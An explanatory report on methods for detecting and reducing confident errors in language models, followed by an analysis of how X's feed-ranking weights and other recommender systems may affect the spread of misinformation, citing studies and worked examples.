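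The main drawback is the extra computation, since the model has to produce ten more answers to every question. The software can also group answers wrongly. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the software flagged the difference as a sign of confabulation, although both answers were right. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) adds that the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers.

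### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains, entropy compares a model's answers only with one another. Ten identical wrong answers therefore score 0, just like ten identical right ones. Even if the model gives the same wrong answer only 90% of the time, all ten samples will contain that answer about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the score will still be 0.

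*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave the same answer all ten times in about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. The share is much higher among errors to which a model assigns a very high probability. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They called an error confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The base models made confident errors on 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions, and the post-trained models on 2.5% to 9.3%. When the researchers sampled ten more answers, the models repeated the same false name for 68.4% of the confident errors made after post-training.

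Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51, roughly chance, in post-trained ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found, also in post-trained models. Huang and colleagues describe resampling only the questions with confident errors, which may explain their low figure.

Frontier models can also be consistently wrong. In a small test reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 difficult science questions ten times each. Its average self-consistency was 94%, but its most common answer to each question was right only 58% of the time.

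Other remedies applied at the time of answering do little about confident errors either. Huang and colleagues tried five of them on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Remedy | Confident errors removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Ask it to reconsider its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Sample ten answers and take a vote | 6.8% | 97.4% |
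| Contrast the model's middle and late layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Abstain when token probabilities are spread out | 4.8% | 97.0% |

A general instruction to be cautious had the worst trade-off, removing about a third of the correct answers but almost none of the confident errors.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still producing its answer. They had several models write long, detailed answers, and used Claude with web search to label each name or date as supported or not. From these labels the probe learned a set of weights, w, and a constant, b. At each token it computes

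p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of numbers in one of the model's last layers, σ (sigma) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented item. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A stronger version of the probe, which also makes small adjustments to the model, reached 0.90. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine items, it caught 72% of the invented ones. At those rates, in an answer with 80 genuine names and dates and 20 invented ones, it would catch about 14 of the inventions, miss 6 and wrongly flag 8 genuine items.

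Semantic entropy did much better on short trivia answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.91 for two post-trained Llama models. This is another reason to doubt that post-training generally makes the method useless.

The researchers also tried stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" as soon as the probe's score got too high. Reducing hallucination meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical. Labelling errors may be part of the problem. In a check with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes also aren't designed to catch a false link between real things, such as a real judge credited with another judge's ruling.

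*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from badly built tests. The study compared 22 methods on up to 12 open models. Four of its six test sets put the answers in the prompt, and on one of these, a simple comparison of wording achieved an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. On HaluBench, where models wrote their own answers, the best probes trained on labelled errors still reached about 0.91, while methods that needed no labels did little better than chance.

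On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved passages, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Current probes therefore seem to offer little help when a chatbot that searches cites a real source for a claim the source doesn't support, which is a common failure.

A probe also can't supply the right answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity along the direction that reveals a hallucination did not correct the hallucination. Using a probe also requires access to that activity, which for most frontier models only the developer has.

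### Asking a second model

Another way to catch a repeated error is to run the answer through a different model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures the probability a second model assigns to each token of the first model's answer. In one example, the first model confidently gives the wrong answer, "1942", and the second assigns that token a low probability. The second model reads the answer once and generates no text, so this takes far less compute than sampling ten answers.

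Using one model to check another fails when both make the same mistake, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options each. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so a more accurate checker may not be more independent.

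A vote among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

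A second model can also flag errors in sound work. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models checked written reasoning in which researchers had planted errors, and caught 50% to 88% of the hallucinations and 30% to 68% of the omissions. In a comparison of prompts, asking specifically about omissions caught 90% of them but also led to false alarms on half of the error-free reasoning.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

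Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. For reasoning tasks, developers commonly reward a model only for getting the final answer right. This makes models less well calibrated, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues changed the reward to encourage models to report their confidence accurately.

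The first attempt used the threshold rule directly. Each training question stated a confidence threshold, and the penalty for a wrong answer matched it. This didn't work because the model barely adjusted to the threshold and abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

They then had the model give both an answer and a confidence, p, between 0 and 1. Software could later withhold any answer whose confidence was below the user's threshold. The reward was

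R = 2p − p² for a right answer, and R = −p² for a wrong one

This reward averages the threshold rewards over every threshold from 0 to 1, so training no longer depends on any particular threshold. An answer with a stated confidence of 90% receives a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01.

Accurate confidence is the best policy under this rule. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

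2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

which is highest when p equals q. A model with a 20% chance of being right can expect 0.04 if it reports 20%, but −0.45 if it reports 90%. Since the best possible reward is q², the model also still gains from getting more answers right.

Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 100 very hard ones. It solved 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for the same model trained on the usual right-or-wrong reward, so the new reward did not reduce accuracy. If the system withheld answers with a confidence below 50%, it would make the right choice (giving a correct answer or withholding a wrong one) 78% of the time, up from 39%. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones less reliably, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.90. However, GPT-5 was only prompted to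 state its confidence, while the small model had been trained on this task.

The skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model was right 5.8% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training. With the 50% cut-off, it chose correctly whether to answer 54% of the time, up from 14%. But it could answer so few questions correctly that never answering would have been the right choice 94% of the time. The researchers correctly describe its calibration as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but both models were poorly calibrated.

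Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The standard method keeps widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities, even when the model has no relevant knowledge. Huang and colleagues put a limit on the gap, with a tighter limit for questions where the model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, the model trained with the limit made 35% fewer confident errors than the one trained with the standard method. After one pass it made only 2.4% fewer, so most of the benefit came from preventing the damage of prolonged training.

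### Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

Changing a prompt is easier than retraining a model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, states how answers are scored and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4.

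Researchers tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they prompted it for its best guess to see whether it could have answered correctly.

| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, plain prompt | 97% | 99.9% | 96.3% |
| Questions answered, I-CALM | 56.4% | 70.6% | 44.7% |
| Wrong share of answers, plain prompt | 53.3% | 44.4% | 68.3% |
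| Wrong share of answers, I-CALM | 35.5% | 32.2% | 51.5% |
| Correct answers kept, I-CALM | 80.8% | 87.9% | 80.5% |

The I-CALM prompt needs almost no extra computation, but the models withheld between 12% and 20% of their correct answers. Inviting a model to say "I don't know" when unsure did much worse, with GPT-5 mini keeping only 47% of its correct answers and Llama answering almost nothing. But for GPT-5 mini, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM at the same number of answers.

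The models did not follow the payoffs very closely. Answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, where p is the chance of being right, so it beats the 0.4 points for abstaining only when p is above 70%. A model that judged its chances accurately and followed the payoffs would have been wrong in fewer than 30% of its answers, but all three models were wrong more often.

Extreme payoffs had odd effects too. Raising the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to about 29%, even though the model would then have scored best by never answering. The prompt seems to work partly by making abstention sound acceptable, and much less by getting the model to weigh its chances of being right.

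### Stating the penalty in the test

Kalai and colleagues recommend that test questions include their own marking rules, and they call such a question an "open rubric". Developers could add these rules to existing tests without writing new questions.

The scores from their SimpleQA experiment show how much the marking affects whether a remedy looks worthwhile. The remedy here is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Each cell below gives a model's average score per question, first without the remedy and then with it.

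| | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

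The remedy lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. It raises every model's score in the second column, which uses the same answers but subtracts a point for each wrong one.

The difference between those two columns is the share of wrong answers, so the table also shows how many correct answers the remedy loses and how many wrong ones it avoids. Per hundred questions, Gemini lost about 10 correct answers and avoided 19 wrong ones. GPT-5 lost 7 and avoided 30, Grok lost 13 and avoided 32, and Claude lost 3 and avoided 10. For Gemini, the remedy is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and the threshold is lower for the other three. The remedy also takes three model calls per question, two to answer and one to compare the answers, instead of one. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56.

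Penalising errors is thus enough to make the remedy look good, even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also lets models adapt. With a penalty of 1 and no remedy, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. With no penalty, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question told it to guess.

The gains in the third column, where the models picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, are less informative. They show that a developer can add a consistency check without losing accuracy on tests that ask for a best guess.

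Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still guess too much in ordinary conversation. A company that deploys a model for a particular purpose, such as answering questions about drug doses, could state the penalty on its users' behalf. Even then, the model might answer too often, as all four models did at the higher penalties.

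### Do users prefer confident answers?

A common objection is that people like confident answers, so a company whose assistant often admitted uncertainty would lose customers. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people reward assertive answers, and think this contributes to confident errors when developers train models on people's preferences. Their own experiment suggests that such training can make a model less reliable. Between the first and eighth passes of standard preference training, a Mistral model's confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

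The experiments on these remedies scored answers against reference answers or labels and did not track whether people kept using a more cautious assistant. But they show that the objection is stronger against some remedies than others. Few users would accept a probe that removes half of the correct answers. The calibrated Qwen model, however, solved slightly more problems than its conventionally trained counterpart, and users who want its best guess can set the threshold to zero and see every answer with the model's confidence in it.

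Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore warnings that an answer is uncertain, and suggest that it may be better not to show those users doubtful answers at all.

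## How does a feed decide what to show, and why might that favour falsehood?

When someone opens X's For You feed, software picks a few dozen posts out of millions. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Pan Li and Shuang Gao reconstructed the version of this software that X published in March 2023, because that version was running during the 2024 US election campaign, when the posts in their study were written.

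### From 1,500 posts to one score

The 2023 system began by gathering about 1,500 candidate posts. A simple statistical model, the Light Ranker, shortened the list. The remaining posts went to the Heavy Ranker, a neural network that used several thousand pieces of information about the user, the author, the post and earlier engagement. For each post, it estimated the probability that this user would like it, repost it, reply to it, react negatively to it, and so on. The system then multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results:

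S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. The weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Posts with higher scores appeared higher in the feed.

The network learns to predict the probabilities from what users did in the past, and the company sets the weights according to how much it values each action. Neither depends on whether a post is true, so a true post and a false one with the same predicted reactions get the same score.

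In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that the 2023 release left out the trained network and the data behind it to protect users' privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't run the system to find out why a particular post ranked where it did. He considered the weights the most important thing the company revealed. The company kept them separate from the code because it changes them often.

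### Two posts compared

Suppose the network makes these predictions for one user and two posts:

| | Like | Repost | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Post B | 5% | 2% | 1.5% |

With the 2023 weights, the scores are

A: 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.2675

B: 0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.015 = 0.2475

Post A ranks higher, although the user is only a third as likely to reply to it as to Post B. Likes and reposts make up three-quarters of A's score, while replies make up more than four-fifths of B's.

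The two posts would tie if a reply had a weight of 15.5, and X has used weights on both sides of that. On the day of the 2023 release, a former Facebook data scientist read the published formula as valuing a reply at 27 reposts, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. By August 2026 the weight was down to 5, but X adds 15 to it for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. With the other two weights held fixed, the scores change as follows:

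| Weight of a reply | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (March 2023) | 0.335 | 0.450 | B |
| 13.5 (later in 2023) | 0.2675 | 0.2475 | A |
| 5 (August 2026) | 0.225 | 0.120 | A |
| 20 (August 2026, mutual followers) | 0.300 | 0.345 | B |

At a weight of 5, A's lead grows from 8% to 88%.

### What changed in 2026

X released a new version of its system on 19 January 2026. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that it replaced hand-written rules with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. The transformer predicts how a user will react to each post, and X's documentation still describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. Gregor Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged this version less transparent than people might assume. Preferences that a network learns from data can't be read in its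 code the way hand-written rules can.

The working weights followed on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply or a quote (a repost with the user's own comment) and 20 for copying a post's link. Negative reactions have much larger weights, such as −234 for reporting a post. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes.

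This is a misreading, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct it. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of people who have already done so. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so reports need a large weight to have any effect. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

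JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, describes several adjustments the system makes after calculating the weighted sum. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, for example, and lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts so that one person doesn't fill the feed. It can also move a post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth place, which gives new accounts some chance of an audience.

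X has kept adjusting the weights since. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's account of the December release, Peter Mick reports that a like now has a weight of 0.708. He also found labels for posts designed to draw replies, and a description in which X says such posts get no credit for their predicted replies. The public code doesn't show whether X has started withholding that credit.

### Can quick reactions stand in for replies?

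Li and Gao think that adding up the weighted probabilities in itself helps unreliable sources. A like or a repost takes one click, often without reading, whereas a reply or a quote requires the user to write something. They call the first kind of reaction fast and the second slow, after a theory in psychology that separates quick, automatic thinking from effortful thinking. In a sum, enough of one kind can make up for a lack of the other, as it does for post A. Making up for one percentage point of reply probability took 27 points of like probability with the 2023 weights and takes 10 with the August weights. Any set of positive weights allows this exchange, though the rate varies.

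If posts from unreliable sources mostly attract quick reactions, they will get more exposure from a sum than from a rule that also demands replies. To check whether they do, Li and Gao used a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 election. They labelled posts by the websites they linked to, which gave a label to only about 2% of them. They then compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts that had drawn the same total engagement:

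| Average per post | Low-credibility | High-credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The difference in the last row is large partly because that row excludes likes, the most common reaction. With likes included, replies make up roughly 12% of engagement for low-credibility posts and 15% for high-credibility ones, based on the averages in the table.

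Nobody outside X can rerun its feed with a different formula, so Li and Gao used a simulation to estimate how much this matters for exposure. They trained their own network on the election posts, scored 5,000 of them, and gave each post exposure in proportion to its score. Simulated users then reacted at random, with the predicted probabilities. In a test on 18,884 labelled posts, the simulated feed divided exposure much as the real one had, with low-credibility posts receiving 22.1% of the simulated exposure and 20.6% of the actual views.

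Li and Gao then replaced the sum with three rules that give quick reactions less weight when a post isn't expected to draw replies or quotes. They propose one of these, a threshold, as a remedy. Under all three, low-credibility posts lost exposure relative to high-credibility ones, as their explanation predicts.

However, this advantage is only relative to those other rules. On X itself, the average low-credibility post received about a third as many views as the average high-credibility post. Li and Gao claim only that the sum holds unreliable sources back less than a different formula would, not that it puts them ahead of reliable ones.

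The network's predictions also suggest that quick reactions gave low-credibility posts little advantage under the 2023 weights. On the matched posts, it gave low-credibility posts a 32.3% chance of a repost and a 48.5% chance of a like, against 30.3% and 46.6% for high-credibility posts. After weighting, those differences add only about 0.03 points to a low-credibility post's score. The chance of a reply was 23.8% against 28.2%, which lowers the score by about 0.6 points. Low-credibility posts therefore already lost far more from their lack of replies than they gained from their extra likes and reposts. Post A, which got three-quarters of its score from quick reactions, is an extreme case by comparison.

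A lower reply weight should reduce that penalty, but Li and Gao found no clear effect when they put X's August weights into the simulation. Neither the order of posts (which had a 0.995 correlation with the old order) nor the exposure gap between the two kinds of source changed much. X's weight for quotes was higher than the one they had assumed, which may have offset part of the cut to the reply weight.

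The simulation has several limitations. The reconstructed network used 18 features of the post, its author and the time of day, but none of the detailed information X's network has about each viewer, so it gave a post the same score for everyone. It also wasn't retrained as the feed changed. The simulation made exposure proportional to score, so a rule that lowered a post's score was bound to lower its exposure. Narayanan notes that on the real platform, a post whose score doubles can get more or less than twice the reach.

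A more serious problem is that the labels describe sources rather than individual claims. When a language model rated the claims in 400 of the posts, the misleading posts didn't depend more on quick reactions than the rest. Li and Gao repeated the check with 851 posts that had Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate. Users rated 805 of these posts as misleading in their notes, yet posts with notes depended less on quick reactions than similar posts without them. The substitution argument may therefore explain part of the reach of unreliable websites, but the study provides no evidence that it explains the reach of false claims.

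One possible explanation is that people reply to false claims to dispute them. This also casts doubt on the idea that replies are reflective, since an insult or "this is fake" takes only a few seconds to type. Li and Gao found that longer posts and posts by well-established authors drew relatively more replies, which fits their view. Their results also held under three other ways of dividing the actions into fast and slow, but neither finding shows that the replies were thoughtful. If many are angry, a high weight on replies rewards provocation, and X's new labels for reply bait suggest that the company has seen people exploit this weighting.

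### Novelty and emotion

Falsehoods may also spread well because people like to share them, however the feed ranks them. The best-known evidence is *The Spread of True and False News Online*, which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published in 2018. They collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is an original post and all the reposts that descend from it. Each cascade in the study carried a claim that fact-checking organisations had judged. False claims were 70% more likely than true ones to be reposted, and true claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

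Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that false claims spread partly because they are novel. False claims differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous two months, and people may share surprising news because it makes them look well informed. Emotion may also help false claims spread. Replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust, which is further evidence against treating a reply as a sign of careful thought. The evidence for both explanations is correlational, since nobody varied how novel or disgusting a claim was.

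Twitter introduced its ranked timeline only in 2016, after most of the study period, so false claims can spread faster than true ones without ranking. For later years, though, we can't use records of who shared what to separate the effect of people's choices from that of the feed, because the feed determines which posts people have a chance to share. Li and Gao therefore studied the formula instead.

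In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same cascades. The original paper had reported that false claims spread faster, deeper (through longer chains of reposts) and more broadly than true ones. But large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size, nearly all of these differences disappeared. False claims seem to spread the same way as true ones, except that each person who sees them is somewhat more likely to pass them on.

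A small difference of that kind can have a large effect. Suppose each post or repost of a true claim leads to 0.8 further reposts on average. The expected size of the cascade is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 5. If each post or repost of a false claim leads to 0.9, an eighth more, the expected size is 10, twice as large.

These cascades cover only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. A true claim that needed checking is unlikely to be typical of true news, so the result is about contested claims. It doesn't conflict with Li and Gao's finding that reliable sources draw more engagement overall, because their reliable sources are mainstream news outlets, and fact-checkers never examine most of what those outlets post.

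If false claims have a small advantage in reposts, a feed that ranks by predicted engagement can increase that advantage. The network learns from past behaviour which posts people tend to share and predicts more reposts for similar ones, so the feed ranks them higher. The network only needs a pattern in wording, topic or author that correlates with sharing, and it can find one without any information about whether the posts are true.

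### Feedback from earlier clicks

A feed's past choices also affect its later ones, because users can only react to posts it has shown them, and the system uses those reactions to choose the next posts. According to JOPR, a user's recent activity directly affects which candidate posts the current version of X's system retrieves. Someone who opens two posts about a rumour out of curiosity may therefore see more about it. Narayanan argues that this history matters more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same records of behaviour will usually act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records.

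Popularity can create a similar loop across users. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues studied this with a simple model and two experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Each user sees a ranked list of news articles, clicks on one, and can then highlight it, which stands for a like or a share. The click adds 1 point to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds another η (eta) points. The next user sees the most popular articles at the top of the list.

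People tend to click on what they see first. In the model, each step down the list divides an article's chance of a click by a constant, β (beta). If β were 1.2, the first of ten equally appealing articles would be about five times as likely to get a click as the last (1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2). An article that gets ahead early, even by luck, therefore tends to stay ahead.

Rewarding highlights gives more influence to the readers who highlight most. In the experimental data, people with more extreme political views highlighted articles more often. Suppose two articles each get 20 clicks, but moderate readers highlight the first twice and more extreme readers highlight the second six times. If only clicks count, the articles tie at 20 points. If each highlight adds 100 points (η = 100, the highest value in the simulations), the second article leads by 620 points to 220. It moves up the list, where moderate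 readers are more likely to click on it too.

D'Ignazi and colleagues also varied personalisation, meaning how far left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each got a ranking based on their own group's clicks. In simulations with 250 users, across a wide range of settings, rewarding highlights and personalising the list made the articles users clicked on more extreme and widened the gap between left and right. An experiment with human participants, which compared a neutral ranking with one that did both, supported this. Because the experiment changed both at once, only the simulations can indicate how much each contributes.

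These results concern political slant, not accuracy. The loop would favour falsehoods if the people who react most also prefer unreliable articles, which is plausible, but D'Ignazi and colleagues didn't test it. If the most active readers on a topic were careful experts, the same ranking would instead spread the articles they chose.

### Feeds that rank by viewing time

Besides deliberate actions such as likes, reposts and replies, feeds can use unintentional signals, especially how long people look at something. Narayanan was pleased to find no sign of viewing time in Twitter's 2023 formula, because he expects its use to spread "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking", including posts they would never choose to share. X has since added a small reward of 0.004 points for each second it expects a user to spend on a post. Thirty seconds would add 0.12 points, as much as a 24% chance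 of a like at the August weight.

Viewing time matters far more on TikTok, which plays one video at a time on a full screen and can measure how long each one is watched, even if the viewer never taps anything. In 2021, *The New York Times* described an internal document that gave a simplified version of TikTok's score. It was also a weighted sum, with terms for predicted likes, comments and playing time.

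Li and Gao's distinction between fast and slow reactions doesn't carry over easily to such a feed. Watching a video to the end takes no effort, but it can reflect close attention. Someone who watches a false health claim in disbelief, or to work out what is wrong with it, gives it the same viewing time as someone who believes it. Sharing is different, since people can decline to put their name to something they doubt.

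A TikTok video also depends less on its author's followers or on reposts to spread, so a false one from an unknown account can reach a large audience if its first viewers keep watching. Li and Gao's data come only from X, so they can't show whether false videos hold people's attention longer than true ones.

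## Do recommender systems show people more misinformation?

To find out whether a feed shows people more misinformation than they would otherwise see, researchers have to record the posts it shows, judge which are false, and compare the result with another feed. Many of the studies cited on this question skip at least one of these steps, and those that include all three have mixed results. In November 2022, for example, Twitter's ranked feed showed election rumours to right-leaning accounts about twice as often as its chronological feed did, but it showed them far fewer links to unreliable websites.

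### How researchers find out what a feed shows

One method is to create accounts controlled by software, often called sock puppets. Researchers give each account an age, a location or a list of people to follow, and record the posts it receives. This lets them change one thing at a time, but the accounts don't behave like people. Suppose one in ten recommended videos promotes a conspiracy theory. A viewer with no interest in such videos might choose one of them one time in a hundred, while software that chooses at random will do so one time in ten. If the platform treats each choice as a sign of interest, the gap grows because it recommends more of these videos to the software. An account that follows every suggestion shows where a recommender could lead someone, which is usually further than most people go.

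An account that never clicks on anything has the opposite problem, because it doesn't capture how the feed would adapt to a person's reactions. Audit results can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings hold only for a short time.

A second method is to ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feeds. This captures the feeds of real users with existing histories, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the extension can't record what they do in a phone app. It is also hard to tell whether a feed is full of rumours because of the ranking or because of years of the volunteer's own choices.

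The third method uses the platform's own data. A company can randomly assign users to a ranked or a chronological feed, which is the best way to isolate the effect of ranking. But outsiders depend on the company for access, and the company can change the system during the experiment. Facebook let academics run such an experiment before the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the ranked feed contained a smaller share of posts from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues later argued that temporary measures Facebook had introduced around the election may have caused this difference.

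All three methods require a choice between measuring misinformation as a share of the posts people see and measuring the total amount they see. In an experiment on Twitter, Bandy and Lazovich found that the ranked feed had a lower rate of mildly abusive posts but that its users saw more of them in total. This can happen if ranking makes people read more. For example, someone who sees 100 posts, 3% of them abusive, sees three abusive posts, while someone who sees 200 posts, 2% of them abusive, sees four.

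### Rumours and unreliable links on Twitter

The election figures come from Duskin and colleagues, who created 20 Twitter accounts in September 2022. Each began by following one candidate for the US Senate. Twice a day, software made each account follow six more, chosen either from Twitter's suggestions or from people its existing contacts had retweeted. Twitter restricted two of the accounts, which left 18. By November, five followed mostly left-leaning accounts, five followed mostly right-leaning ones and eight followed a mix.

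From 2 to 25 November, the software logged in twice a day and saved the first 50 tweets from each account's ranked and chronological feeds, about 90,000 in all. It never liked, replied to or shared anything. The researchers matched the tweets against a collection of posts about 135 election rumours, such as the claim that using a Sharpie would invalidate a ballot, and a list of websites that often fail fact-checks. The table shows how many sessions contained at least one match.

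| Accounts followed | Rumour, chronological | Rumour, ranked | Unreliable link, chronological | Unreliable link, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning | 2.5% | 0.4% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| Mixed | 2.6% | 6.0% | 43.8% | 32.3% |
| Mostly right-leaning | 14.2% | 28.3% | 92.5% | 27.1% |

For rumours, only the increase among right-leaning accounts was statistically significant, with 68 sessions instead of 34 across five accounts. The labels are based only on whether a tweet is about a rumour, so a tweet disputing the rumour might also count.

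The ranked feed showed fewer links to unreliable sites because it showed fewer links of every kind. Right-leaning accounts saw 2,394 links in the chronological feed, 708 of them to unreliable sites, and 270 in the ranked feed, 84 of them to unreliable sites. The proportion was about 30% in both feeds. For other accounts, the proportion roughly doubled in the ranked feed, from about 4% to 9% for left-leaning accounts and from 11% to 20% for mixed accounts.

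Both the total number of links to unreliable sites and their proportion are useful measures. Someone who used the ranked feed encountered fewer of these links, and for that person the total matters more than the proportion. But false claims can also spread as plain text or screenshots, which a count of links will miss. A company could therefore improve its score by discouraging links, without reducing the number of false claims.

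Other studies of Twitter that rated sources also disagree. In a three-week experiment with volunteers, Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that the ranked feed contained less news, and that this news came from slightly more trustworthy sources. Bandy and Diakopoulos used automated accounts in an earlier period and found that major news brands and junk news sites both gained a larger share of exposure.

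Whom an account followed made a bigger difference than the ranking. Even in the chronological feed, right-leaning accounts encountered rumours in almost six times as many sessions as left-leaning ones. Duskin and colleagues see this as evidence against the "filter bubble", the idea that algorithms drive people towards ever more partisan content.

### Why do low-credibility accounts get more reactions?

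Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) is the widest comparison between platforms. It covers October 2025 and follows a first round in March and April of that year, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers classed an account as low-credibility if it had shared at least two false or misleading posts, and as high-credibility if at least 95% of its posts were trustworthy and informative. Accounts that fit neither description often posted opinion.

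The first three columns of figures below show average interactions (likes, comments and shares) per post for every 1,000 followers. The last column shows the proportion, weighted by views, of posts in the project's separate sample that were false or misleading.

| | High-credibility | Low-credibility | Neither | False or misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27 | 38.2 | 25% |
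| Facebook | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 15% |
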